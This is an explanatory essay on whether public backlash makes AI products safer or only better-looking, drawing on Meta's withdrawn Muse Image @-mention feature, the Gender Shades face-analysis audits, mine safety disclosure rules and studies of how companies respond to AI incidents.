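# Does public backlash against AI products make them safer, or only make them look better?

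## What backlash is, and how to tell a safer product from one that only looks safer

Public criticism has changed many AI products. Companies have taken chatbots offline after offensive answers, stopped selling facial recognition to the police, and postponed features they had already announced. Microsoft, for example, postponed Recall, a Windows feature that keeps a searchable record of what was on the user's screen. In most of these cases the critics wanted a safer product, but a change made in response to criticism can make a product less dangerous, make it look less dangerous, or do some of both.

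### Terms

Backlash here means public criticism strong enough to threaten a company with some loss, such as subscribers, a contract, staff or a week of senior managers' time. It can come from users, the press, researchers, campaigners, business customers or the company's own employees. Even a well-founded complaint does not count if it threatens no such loss.

Backlash can change both underlying risk and optics, which discussions of "responsible AI" tend to conflate. Underlying risk is how likely a system is to cause harm in use, and how bad that harm would be, whatever people think of it. Optics is how safe or responsible a product or company appears to outsiders. Either can change without the other. Fixing a security hole without announcing it lowers the risk but leaves the optics unchanged, and an apology can restore a company's reputation without any change to the software. Disclosure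 can even change the two in opposite directions, since a company that announces a flaw in order to fix it may look worse while its product becomes safer.

Outsiders can only be angry about harm they know of. Harm is visible if they can notice it and trace it to a particular product, as with a screenshot of a chatbot insulting a user. Harm is hidden if they cannot notice it, if they cannot trace it to a product, or if it has not happened yet. For example, a lending model that rejects slightly too many creditworthy applicants does hidden harm, because no single applicant can see the pattern.

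Backlash may also change an industry without improving any one product, through selection, which is its effect over many products and years on which products and practices survive. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) reports that one Google Earth AI feature lasted a single day. A product manager elsewhere who read that might drop a similar plan before anyone outside heard of it. Selection directly favours whatever draws less anger, which need not be safer.

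Backlash is different from regulation and lawsuits, although people often credit it with their results. A legislature or agency imposes regulation, which carries penalties and binds a company even after the public stops being angry. In a lawsuit, a court applies existing law to a claimant's injury. Backlash has no legal force, so a company can wait it out. But it requires no statute or evidence that would satisfy a judge, so it can put pressure on a company within days, even over legal conduct. It can also lead to regulation and lawsuits, since campaigners who have won a product's withdrawal may go on to ask for a law, and publicity may bring claimants forward.

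Some people think backlash makes AI products safer. Others think it changes only how companies present them. A third view is that backlash fixes products, but only the parts that outsiders can see.

### What a company can change

A company under criticism can respond at quite different depths, and the useful way to sort its responses is by what they touch.

- The message: the company apologises, renames the feature, rewrites the description or adds a warning. The software works as before, so the risk falls only as far as users read the warning and act on it.
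- Who has access: the company sets an age limit, turns a default off, restricts the product to some countries or customers, or makes users get permission from the people they affect. The same software then serves fewer or different uses.
- A filter on outputs: a separate check blocks certain requests or results. The model behind the filter can still produce them, and anyone who finds a wording that slips past gets the old behaviour.
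- The model or the architecture: the company retrains the model, or changes how the product stores, moves and protects data, as Microsoft did with Recall.
- The whole product: a withdrawal takes a product or feature out of use, for a time or for good. A moratorium is an announced halt to a sale or use, usually voluntary and often without an end date; some sellers of facial recognition chose this.
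- A binding rule: the company becomes subject to a law, a court settlement or a contract that it cannot drop when the news moves on.

These responses are not ranked by safety. When the danger comes from who is using a system, restricting access may reduce it more than months of retraining would. One company can also go through several of these responses in turn, for mixed reasons, and a withdrawal that follows criticism may have had another cause.

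### Four questions

Announcements arrive while attention is at its height, and they describe the response in the company's own terms. Four questions get behind them.

1. Did the company change the cause of the harm? To answer, one has to say what the harm was and how the product produced it, and then check whether the change touched that mechanism or something near it.
2. Did an independent re-test confirm the change? An independent re-test is a test of the changed product by someone outside the company. A company's own test can be honest and still miss the point, because the company picks what to measure.
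3. Did the change last once attention passed? A company may restore a feature under another name. It may also fall into decoupling, which means adopting a policy in public while daily practice stays as it was.
4. Did the risk move to another product, seller or customer? Displacement is the movement of a risk when one company withdraws: the police force that loses one supplier of facial recognition signs with another.

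"Nobody knows" is a common answer to all of these questions, and it does not mean "no". A product that nobody has re-tested may well be safer, but its critics have no way to tell.

### Meta's Muse Image feature

An episode from July 2026 shows how to apply these questions. Meta, which owns Instagram, released an image generator called Muse Image on 7 July. *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) presented it as a tool for restoring old family photographs, trying out hairstyles and redesigning a room. Another function, which had more serious consequences, let users type the @-name of a public Instagram account into a prompt so that the model would use that account's photographs as references for a new picture.

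Meta's AI image tool could use pictures from any adult's public account unless the account holder turned off a setting under "Sharing and reuse". Meta's policy was not to notify people when somebody used their pictures, as PYMNTS reported in *Meta Shuts Down AI Image Tool Following Backlash* (2026). A CNET reporter put a colleague's face on a pirate in less than a minute, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *Ex-Muse Me?* (2026), and the colleague didn't know until someone told her. The setting does seem to have worked. In Digital Camera World's *Instagram's controversial AI won't just copy your face*, a reporter who had turned reuse off got no picture from the tool, and had to try three usernames before finding a profile whose settings allowed it.

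The dispute was therefore over the default. The consumer group Public Citizen objected in *Meta AI Image Generation Feature Is an Egregious Invasion of User Privacy* that Meta had asked nobody for permission and that pictures would remain even after the people in them opted out. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, urged all Instagram users to opt out, and the talent agency CAA demanded documented consent. Meta at first stood by the product. According to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026), it told reporters that the tool had built-in protections against violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people. Alexandr Wang, the head of Meta's AI laboratory, added that the company was "being thoughtful about what the next steps for that product should be".

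On the afternoon of 10 July, about 77 hours after the launch, Meta added a note to the top of its original post. Meta wrote that it had meant to offer a useful tool and give people control over their public content, but had learned from the response that the feature "missed the mark" and had removed it. It did not mention any harm or make any promise about pictures that users had already generated.

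Meta removed the @-mention of public accounts but kept the photo editor, the ready-made prompts, more than thirty effects for Instagram Stories, image generation inside WhatsApp chats in some countries, and the plan to extend the model to Facebook, Messenger and advertisers. The model's abilities did not change. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026) had described a system that can combine many reference images, including images of people, in one picture. Users can still supply those images themselves from photographs they hold, as Morgan pointed out in *Why Did Meta Disable Its Deepfake AI Tool?* In the terms above, this was a change in access, because strangers could no longer use the generator to draw directly on photos of people from Instagram.

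The product's public image recovered before anyone could have examined the product. On Thursday, SAG-AFTRA called anything short of a conspicuous opt-in "an utter miscalculation of public sentiment". After Meta removed the feature on Friday, a spokesperson called the decision "the responsible thing to do", according to Bueno Rebolledo and Dey's Reuters report, *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*.

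Removing the feature stopped Instagram from feeding people's photographs into strangers' prompts without asking, so Meta did eliminate the cause of that harm. The removal did less to prevent realistic fakes of real people who never agreed to them. Tutor (2026), in *Meta Abandons Its AI-Generating Tool, but Public-Safety Guardrails Are Needed*, argued that the feature gave users no new ability. They could already save a photograph and upload it to an image generator, and Meta had only made this easier.

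Effort does matter, because the harm from such a tool depends partly on how many people bother to use it. But making a fake is still easy. Instagram lets other users download public images by default, as Huard (2026) noted in *Meta's Muse Image Backlash Isn't the Win You Think It Is*, so people now have to download a picture and upload it instead of entering a username. The extra steps probably stop idle jokers more often than extortionists, who do more damage and have a reason to persist. This is a guess, because Meta has not said how many pictures people made in those three days, and nobody has measured how that number changed afterwards.

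Some people also objected to Meta training its AI on public posts. The law firm CMS's *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026) listed the use of those posts to train an image generator among the main concerns. Training adjusts a model on large amounts of material before anyone uses it, whereas the withdrawn feature consulted particular photographs when a user made a request. Huard wrote in September that Meta still trains its AI on public posts, so the backlash did not resolve that complaint. Huard's employer sells a service that removes personal data from the web and benefits when readers worry about privacy, but the distinction between training and the withdrawn feature holds regardless.

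Part of the change needs no re-test, because anyone with the app could see whether typing a stranger's username still worked. The protections that Meta cited in its defence do need one, because they are now the only safeguard when someone uploads a stranger's photograph. No outside test of them from after 10 July seems to exist; the reporters' trials came earlier. Such a test would not be hard to design. AFP reported on one by NewsGuard, a group that tracks misinformation, which asked rival image tools for pictures of politicians with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. ChatGPT declined, but NewsGuard concluded from the exercise as a whole that bad actors can easily make convincing fakes. A tester could make similar requests to Muse Image using photographs of volunteers, and could also check whether Meta's invisible watermark survives cropping and screenshots, as Meta says it does.

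The evidence that the removal lasted is fairly good, but it covers a short period. The feature was still gone on 20 October, according to Pixsy's *Meta's Muse Image and your Instagram photos* (2026). Pixsy sells image monitoring, so it would have had good reason to report the feature's return. It also noted that Meta had not said it deleted the pictures users made before the removal.

By late November, a form of @-mention was available on different terms. Meta's *How to create images and videos of yourself or others*, a help page for the Meta AI app and for Vibes, its app for AI videos, explains how people can register their own likeness and choose who may use it: nobody else, followers they approve, followers they follow back, or everyone. They are notified when someone uses it and can delete the result. That comes close to what CAA had demanded. Meta doesn't say when this arrangement began,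 so it is impossible to tell whether the July anger produced it. It also covers only registered likenesses, so it doesn't stop someone from using a saved photograph instead.

No law is known to have forced Meta to act. Tutor thought Meta was within its rights because Instagram's terms of service grant it a licence to "create derivative works" from users' posts. The Decoder thought the opt-out design would probably fail under the EU's data protection rules, and noted that a duty to label deepfakes would begin on 2 August. A label does not give the person shown any say over the picture, and critics on both left and right wanted a rule that would. Public Citizen called on Congress to require consent before companies use anyone's likeness for AI products, and Tutor, who works at the conservative Heritage Foundation, warned that next time consumers "may not be so lucky".

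Displacement is harder to show here than to claim. Rival generators could produce fakes of real people both before 7 July and after 10 July, so their availability alone doesn't show that the risk moved. Showing displacement would require knowing how many people, after losing the @-mention, switched to another company's tool or to the upload button in Muse Image itself. Meta could count the uploads, but not what people do on its rivals' services.

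## The view that backlash makes AI products safer

Meta withdrew its @-mention feature in just over three days, apparently without any law requiring it. People who think backlash makes AI products safer see this as an example of how public pressure normally works. Someone finds a failure, and when it becomes public, users leave, employees object, customers reconsider contracts, the share price drops, or politicians start to talk about a law. The company fixes the product because leaving it alone would hurt the business more. Rivals with similar products then fix theirs before they face the same scrutiny.

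How much backlash improves safety depends a lot on whether the criticised company's competitors change too. If they do, one scandal can improve a whole industry, and the public doesn't have to find every bad product separately.

### Why criticism would lead to repair

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when a product gets worse, customers can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Exit costs the company money but gives it little information, since a chatbot's engineers cannot tell from a fall in subscriptions which answers drove people away. Voice supplies that information, and a screenshot of a bad answer shows them exactly what the chatbot said.

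Hirschman also thought that a company needs some customers who don't react. If everybody left at the first sign of trouble, the company would fail before it could fix the problem. A mixture of alert and inert customers gives it both a warning and enough revenue to respond. So the fact that many users of an AI product never hear about its scandals does not count against this view.

He also saw that when every seller has the same defect, dissatisfied customers may switch from one company to another without forcing any of them to improve, because each company gains some customers as it loses others. Voice can still work in such a market if critics show that the defect is common and identify the companies that have it.

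In *Private Politics* (2003), David Baron, a political economist at Stanford, examined how campaigners and companies settle conflicts without going through legislatures or courts. *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (2007), which he wrote with Daniel Diermeier, models a critics' campaign as a demand, a threat of harm if the company refuses, and a promised reward if it agrees. The reward matters because a company that expected the same abuse either way would have no reason to give in. SAG-AFTRA's quick praise for Meta's withdrawal, which may look hasty, can be seen as this kind of reward.

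In the model, rivals also have a reason to act, because campaigners choose their targets and a company can make itself a less attractive target by changing its conduct in advance. But it only has to change the conduct that campaigners look at.

### What a failure costs

Companies tell investors that AI failures are expensive. The Conference Board, an American business research group, studied the risk warnings in large companies' annual reports and concluded that a single AI lapse "can quickly cascade into customer attrition", investor doubts, regulatory scrutiny and lawsuits, according to Ragan's *More companies see new risks to reputation from AI*. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) notes that the share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. These warnings are weak evidence that AI failures really are expensive,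 because listing a risk takes little effort and helps to protect a company if investors sue.

Share prices are better evidence, but there isn't much of it. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports that shares in five American firms lost an average of 21% in the short term after an AI incident, relative to their expected performance. The wider financial industry lost 0.13% over three days. A 21% loss seems far too large for most AI failures, and in a sample of five, one bad case or one unrelated piece of news could account for much of it. The loss to rivals, if it is real, may be too small for their directors to notice.

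According to Allmendinger and colleagues' summary, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence: Problems and bias*, found that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed that kind of risk. Investors may have lowered the share price when they read the disclosure, which would have given the company an earlier reason to fix the product. But if investors mainly react to surprises, a company can limit the fall in its share price by disclosing the risk in its annual report without fixing the product. The type of risk also matters. According to *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026), which draws on 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles, investors appear to demand a higher return for exposure to at least one category of AI risk, but not for AI risk in general.

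None of these figures can show whether anyone repaired a product. The best evidence on that comes from software that analyses faces.

### Gender Shades and the re-test

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial services that label a photographed face "male" or "female". Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, under its brand Face++, sold them to developers, who could build them into other products.

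The measured accuracy of such software depends on whose faces are in the test. In two existing collections of test photographs, about 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own collection, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries to include many women and a wide range of skin tones. A dermatologist determined each person's grade on a six-point scale of skin type, and the researchers counted the top three grades as darker.

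In tests run in April and May 2017, the services got between 6% and 12% of all faces wrong. The error rates for darker-skinned women were 20.8% (Microsoft), 34.5% (Face++) and 34.7% (IBM), compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Random guessing would be wrong about half the time. Differences between the countries' photographs do not fully explain the gap. The South African portraits had consistent lighting and poses and included many lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people, and every error Microsoft's service made on them involved a darker-skinned woman.

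On 19 December 2017 the researchers sent the companies a version of their results that named nobody, much as computer security researchers warn a vendor before they publish a flaw. They released the names in February 2018, alongside an article in the *New York Times*. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They tested the three named companies again and added Amazon and Kairos, which Gender Shades had not covered. Kairos was a small face recognition firm, and Amazon was selling its Rekognition software to police forces, though it paused those sales in 2020.

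| Company | Named in February 2018 | Error on darker-skinned women, spring 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Gap between best and worst subgroup, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 31.4 points |

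All three named companies had released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about 190. Their overall error rates also fell by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points, so the improvement did not come from making the software less accurate for everyone else. The companies could not have trained their software on the test itself because the researchers had not shared the benchmark, although a determined company could have built something similar from the published description.

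Few AI products that faced backlash were tested by outsiders both before and after the criticism. IBM's case shows why outside tests matter. IBM reported a 3.5% error rate for darker-skinned women on its replica of the benchmark, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was more than 99% confident. A developer who used every answer would have seen an error rate much closer to 17.0%.

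The comparison between named and unnamed companies is suggestive, but it can't show why the named companies improved. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their errors may have been falling too, from a worse starting point. The comparison also included only two unnamed companies, and Buolamwini was measuring the effect of her own audit.

IBM released its new version about two weeks after the *New York Times* article, so it had probably started work when the private warning arrived. It may have wanted to get ahead of publicity it knew was coming, as Baron and Diermeier's model would predict. But it may also have acted because nobody there had broken the results down in this way before, in which case the warning would have been enough without publicity.

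The results for rivals are discouraging. In August 2018, six months after the press reported that face analysis performed poorly on darker-skinned women, Kairos's service still misclassified more than a fifth of them, and Amazon's misclassified nearly a third. The founder of Kairos had already responded to the study in public.

### Safety records in American mines

A study of mining includes the comparison that the face-analysis work lacks. In April 2010 a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Later that year Congress required mine owners that file financial reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their safety records in those reports. The federal mine safety agency had already published these records online since 2000, on a website with little traffic.

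*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines belonging to the 151 companies under this rule with mines whose owners do not report to the SEC. After the rule took effect, citations for safety violations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% in the first group relative to the second. Labour productivity also fell, at a cost of about 0.9% of revenue, which makes it more likely that the companies were spending working time on safety and not just getting better at avoiding citations.

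The two groups had followed similar trends from 2000 until the rule. The researchers also considered whether outrage over the disaster, rather than the reports, might have affected companies that file with the SEC more than the others. They looked at a 2006 mine safety law that also followed fatal accidents but applied to all mines. The two groups had responded to it similarly.

Reputation seems to have been part of the mechanism. When a company had to announce that inspectors had found an imminent danger, its shares fell by 0.41% on average. Mutual funds cut their holdings, and funds with a stated commitment to socially responsible investment cut them most. Investors reacted less when a citation appeared only on the agency's website, which was also public.

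This is good evidence that publicity can make workplaces safer, but regulation also helped a lot. Federal inspectors visited every underground mine at least four times a year and wrote the records. Owners had to report what the law required, and they had to keep reporting after the news stopped covering the disaster.

AI has no comparable system. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies involved. In half of the cases, the company had not mentioned that type of risk before the incident and did not mention it in its next report. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. The researchers describe several companies that changed a product after an incident, and attribute those changes to regulators, courts or the press, not to the filings.

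### Did companies fix only what auditors had tested?

Even if publicity leads companies to fix their products, they may fix only the problems that were publicized. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) found signs of this in face analysis. This objection comes from researchers who produced the best evidence for the view, including Buolamwini.

In October 2019 they tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, which no earlier public audit had covered. Amazon had already received bad publicity because of Raji and Buolamwini's results, published that January. The test covered five tasks and used photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each combination of sex and lighter or darker skin. The figures below are the differences in accuracy, in percentage points, between the subgroups on which each service did best and worst.

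| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying gender | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
| Estimating age | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |
| Naming the celebrity | 3.90 | 6.71 | 10.50 |
| Detecting a smile | 8.02 | 9.75 | 3.00 |
| Finding the face in a picture | 4.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Microsoft and Amazon had almost no gap left on gender, the task in the earlier audits. Microsoft's gap was 0.25 points, or one photograph out of the 400 in each subgroup. Clarifai's gap was close to Microsoft's 2017 gap of 20.8 points. But both Microsoft and Amazon were about 29 points less accurate on age for darker-skinned women than for the group they did best on. Raji and colleagues concluded that outside audits may give companies a reason to fix only the tasks that auditors test in public.

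Some of these results support the view. Amazon's gap on gender was 31 points before anyone publicly named the company and half a point afterwards, so naming a company seems to have worked a second time. Celebrity portraits may be an easier test than parliamentary ones, but Clarifai still did badly on them. The results on celebrity portraits also make it unlikely that Microsoft had merely tuned its software to the parliamentary ones.

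The age result is weaker evidence of neglect than it first appears. The earlier audits did not measure the age gap, so nobody knows whether it had been shrinking or growing. Clarifai, which those audits did not cover, had a smaller age gap than the other two companies, although it was right only 55% of the time, compared with 74% for Microsoft.

Defenders of the view can reply that this is a reason for more audits. If companies fix what auditors publish, auditors should publish results for every task that matters. The mining study gives this reply some support. The new reports dealt almost entirely with citations, but injuries also fell, and Christensen and colleagues found no increase in the kinds of citation that owners did not have to report.

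Companies can also remove a disputed component altogether instead of partly fixing it. Twitter used software to choose which part of a photograph to show in a preview. After outside researchers and its own staff confirmed that the software favoured white faces, Twitter stopped using it for most previews, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025).

More audits would help only if the audited tasks are closely tied to the harm. A safety violation in a mine is close to the injury it might cause, but misclassifying someone's gender is far removed from the harm Buolamwini and Gebru described, in which police accuse an innocent person because software has confused them with someone else. Raji and colleagues add that classifying gender can do harm even when the software is accurate, for example by excluding transgender and non-binary people. Collecting better data can also harm people. To make face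 datasets more diverse, IBM built a collection from Flickr photographs of people who had not agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset.

Police use software that matches faces, which is a different task from classifying them. In 2019, after the three named companies had repaired their gender classifiers, the American standards agency NIST tested 189 matching algorithms. Many of them falsely matched photographs of Asian and African American people 10 to 100 times as often as photographs of white people, depending on the algorithm. The results show that a repair to gender classification could not be relied on as a sign of accurate matching, where errors have more serious consequences. They do not show how much any one of the named companies had improved at matching, because the test covered most of the industry.

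NIST continues to test the algorithms that vendors choose to submit and publishes each one's rate of false matches by sex, age and region of birth. In 2025, those rates still differed widely between groups for many algorithms. This testing is close to a permanent version of the Gender Shades audit, but for face matching, which police use. However, it relies on photographs such as visa pictures and mugshots, while police may search with a blurred still from a shop camera.

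## The view that backlash changes only the presentation

The public knows how much the face-analysis software of Microsoft, Megvii and IBM improved only because Raji and Buolamwini retested it. Most AI products that draw criticism are never retested. People who think backlash changes only the presentation argue that companies know this and so don't fix the underlying product.

People who hold this view argue that users leave and customers reconsider contracts because of what they have come to believe about a company, so the threat ends when that belief changes, whether or not the product has. Changing the belief usually takes less time and money than changing the product. A company can write an apology in an afternoon, while retraining a model can take months and may make it worse at something else. People who cannot see inside the product will also give the company little extra credit for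 retraining. A manager who mainly wants the trouble to stop will therefore deal with the message first, and once the message has worked, it is hard to justify spending money on the product.

### Policies that leave the work unchanged

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explained how an organisation can sincerely adopt a policy and carry on as before. They distinguished an organisation's formal structure, meaning its departments, job titles, policies and stated goals, from the work people do each day. Courts, professional bodies and the public expect certain structures, and an organisation without them looks negligent, so organisations adopt them whether or not they help. For example, a company needs No Smoking signs to protect itself from charges of negligence "regardless of their enforcement". The same passage also mentions safety departments and safety programmes.

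General rules often fit particular work badly. Following them to the letter would slow the work down, but an organisation that dropped them would lose trust. So it keeps the rules and lets staff do what works, a practice called decoupling. Close inspection would expose the gap between the rules and the work, so everyone has a reason to avoid it. Managers keep inspections light, and the agencies and trustees who could demand stricter ones often take the organisation's credentials at face value.

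Backlash could easily change only how an AI company presents itself. Suppose critics attack its hiring software as biased, and it responds by publishing a set of principles and requiring a fairness review before each launch. The managers who announce the review mean it, but engineers with a deadline start filling in the review form after the launch. The company can still show anyone who asks a complete set of forms.

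Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mostly where outsiders find it hard to judge what an organisation produces. They contrasted schools with car makers, whose customers and regulators can inspect each car. Some AI products are easy to judge and others are hard, so their argument does not imply that every response to criticism will be cosmetic. They also took no position on whether decoupled organisations do worse overall, since staff who believe in the official goals may work hard informally to keep things running well. They supported their argument with examples rather than measurements.

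### Ethics washing

Critics of technology companies often call changes in presentation alone ethics washing, by analogy with greenwashing. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, define it as signalling a commitment to ethics without acting in ways that sufficiently match it. Some other writers define it by the company's intentions, but Biddle and colleagues chose behaviour because outsiders can observe it. On their definition, a company that behaves badly but never advertises its ethics is not ethics washing.

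Their main example is the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which Google announced on 26 March 2019 to advise it on hard questions such as facial recognition. The members were unpaid and were to meet four times a year, and Google's research and product teams were free to ignore their advice. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, because people inside and outside the company objected to its membership. The council had no power over products, so Google could create and close it without changing any of them.

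Biddle and colleagues distinguish working ethics offices from symbolic ones by their power, a concept they take from an older theory of how departments gain influence inside an organisation. An office has power if it handles uncertainties that matter to the organisation, if others cannot easily do its job, and if other departments' work depends on it. An outsider can ask what would stop if the company closed the office. If every launch would go ahead on schedule, the office is symbolic, even if its staff are thoughtful.

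The legal scholar Elettra Bietti argues in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) that people have used the word "ethics" to support self-regulation and hands-off government. If a voluntary code persuades legislators that no law is necessary, a change in presentation can leave the public less protected than if the company had done nothing. Bietti also warns against "ethics bashing", in which people dismiss ethics itself because companies have misused the word. Harcourt's *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (2026) says criticism of AI can obscure our own responsibility for the values and behaviour these systems embody.

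### Blame and the choice of words

If companies mainly manage what the public believes, their responses to backlash should depend on those beliefs. Timothy Coombs, a public relations scholar, worked out in detail how this would happen. His situational crisis communication theory starts from the observation that people look for someone to blame when something bad and unexpected happens. The more they blame an organisation, the angrier they get and the more its reputation suffers. A history of similar failures or of treating people badly makes this worse.

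Coombs sorts an organisation's responses by how much responsibility they accept. Denying means rejecting the accusation, attacking the accuser or blaming someone else. Diminishing means offering excuses or arguing that the damage was small. Rebuilding means apologising or paying compensation. He advises managers to accept more responsibility the more the public blames the organisation, so they should deny a false rumour, offer an excuse for an ordinary accident, and apologise fully for deliberate misconduct.

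In this calculation, a product's danger matters only if people blame the company for it. A chatbot that insults a celebrity may do little damage, but everybody can see whose chatbot it was, so the company has good reason to apologise in full. A hospital triage tool that misses a few more heart attacks than the nurses did is far more dangerous, but if nobody has noticed, nobody blames the seller, and it has no reputational reason to respond. Coombs also found that apologising for an accident protects a reputation no better than an excuse does and costs more, and that an overgenerous response can make people suspect the problem is worse than they thought. A company that follows this advice has a reason to admit less than it could.

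Coombs's theory is advice about reputations, though, and most of the research behind it consists of experiments on how people react to what organisations say. Coombs tells managers to protect people from harm before they think about reputation, and to explain what they are doing to prevent a recurrence. A company could follow this advice and also repair its product. Finding out whether companies usually do requires looking at what happened after real incidents.

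### What companies did after 1,060 incidents

Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, made the count that supporters of this view can most easily cite. They took all 1,060 complete entries from before December 2024 in the AIAAIC repository, a volunteer-maintained public collection of incidents and controversies involving AI and other automated systems. After reading through the entries and analysing 200 closely, they drew up ten kinds of action that people take after an incident. They then had the language model GPT-4 Turbo read each entry's summary and linked news articles, list who had done what, and mark which of the ten kinds were present. They instructed the model to count only what the text explicitly said.

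To check the model, three of the researchers coded 200 incidents by hand, 20 for each kind of action. The model's codes matched theirs 87% of the time.

| What followed the incident | Incidents | Share of 1,060 | Model's accuracy on the 20 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement by the company or user responsible | 541 | 51.0% | 85% |
| Investigation | 357 | 33.7% | 80% |
| Lawsuit | 176 | 16.6% | 95% |
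| Removal of content or product recall | 121 | 11.4% | 90% |
| Fine, criminal charge, dismissal or similar | 114 | 10.8% | 95% |
| Change to the AI's design or development | 112 | 10.6% | 80% |
| Public outcry | 95 | 9.0% | 85% |
| Change in law or policy | 79 | 7.5% | 95% |
| Compensation | 65 | 6.1% | 80% |
| Discontinuation of a product or feature | 47 | 4.4% | 85% |

AI companies made statements in 489 incidents and changed a design in 109. Xiao and colleagues conclude that those responsible are "more likely to manage perception than to initiate structural or corrective measures". Some of their cases fit that description. The design company Figma announced a review of an AI feature that seemed to copy existing designs, but never fully disclosed the findings. ProPublica exposed a system that the consultancy McKinsey had built to analyse violence at New York's Rikers Island jail, but the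 jail kept using it.

The coding was 80% accurate, but Xiao and colleagues do not say which way the mistakes went, so the true number of design changes could be well above or below 112. Coding errors alone probably do not explain the wide gap between 51% and 10.6%. But the "statement" category covers denials, excuses, apologies and promises, and most repairs that reach the press are announced in a statement. The figures therefore don't show how many companies made a statement and did nothing else.

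The researchers' first reading of the repository was less bleak. They found that 671 of the 1,060 incidents led to something tangible, such as a refund, a redesign, a policy change or an investigation with consequences. That number includes steps by regulators and others, so it doesn't measure how often companies fixed their products either.

### A larger count, with a category for denial

In a larger study, *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,705 entries from AIAAIC, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, with one news article for each entry. A language model extracted the reported actions taken after each incident and found none in 2,803 entries. Nine more were excluded because of a formatting fault. The model then assigned each of the remaining 6,893 entries up to five of 32 types of response.

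Most of the 32 types came from an existing list of measures for reducing AI risk. Popchanovska and colleagues added a category called "Avoidance and Denial" because the list covered only responses meant to reduce the danger. They see denial as harmful in itself because it delays information that regulators and courts need to act. The model applied this label 288 times, to between 3.3% and 4.4% of the classified entries in each collection. Between 19.5% and 25.2% of entries included a restriction on a system or its use.

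That finding is weaker evidence against the view that companies mostly put on a show than it first appears, because the study separates only outright denial and avoidance from constructive responses. If a company promised a review and never held it, the model would probably have labelled the promise as an investigation. Silence and delay, unlike explicit denials, also rarely make the news, so Popchanovska and colleagues think their denial figure is probably too low.

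They warn that a reported response may be only an announcement, and that a report does not establish that anyone carried out the response or that it worked. When they had a second model compare 375 of the extracted statements with the original articles, 13% were not faithful to the source. Most of these errors dropped the article's hedging or attribution, so a company's claim could be recorded as fact.

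Proponents of this view cite CNET, a technology news site that published AI-written articles containing errors and eventually corrected more than half of the articles. In January 2023 CNET told its staff that it would stop using AI to write articles. In February there were reports that it was preparing to start again, which someone who had read only the January coverage would have missed.

### How organisations abandon an algorithm

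Abandoning a system is hard to dismiss as a change in presentation. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 campaigns for organisations to abandon an algorithm because of its harms, 16 of them outside the United States. By the time of the study, 24 of the systems had been abandoned in at least one place.

The campaigns tended to go through similar stages, though not always in order. Someone discovered that a system existed or was doing harm, and critics gathered evidence and publicised it. The owner answered them, then decided whether to repair the system, drop it or leave it alone. Publicity could work very fast. For four years, Oregon's human services department had been piloting a tool that predicted child maltreatment. It decided to end the pilot two weeks after the Associated Press published a story about the tool, and after a US senator had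 asked about racial bias.

Companies dropped consumer products faster than governments dropped systems used on people who might not know about them. Stand-alone products were easier to drop than systems that other processes depended on. Independent audits and press coverage helped. Complaints that owners settled in private were less likely to lead to a fix. Courts could force an unwilling owner to stop, but this took years. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose home care an algorithm had cut spent 2,000 hours on the case.

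Much of what Johnson and colleagues found fits the presentation view. Several owners denied the harm, then withdrew the denial under public pressure. Most owners who abandoned a system did so by choice, and few publicly explained why. In most cases nobody reviewed the decisions the system had already made, so employers did not reconsider rejected job applicants. In one exception, British exam boards replaced school grades assigned by an algorithm with teachers' assessments.

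PredPol, a company that sold software to predict where crimes would happen, supports both sides. The Los Angeles police stopped using the software, but within about a month PredPol had renamed itself Geolitica. It also dropped a slogan that advertised predictive policing for one that spoke of community policing. The new name changed only the presentation. Public records showed that the company still had contracts with dozens of American cities, many of them previously undisclosed. In 2023 another police technology company, SoundThinking, bought some of its intellectual property and kept versions of the software going. Johnson and colleagues count a system as abandoned if at least one user gave it up, so PredPol is among their 24 cases.

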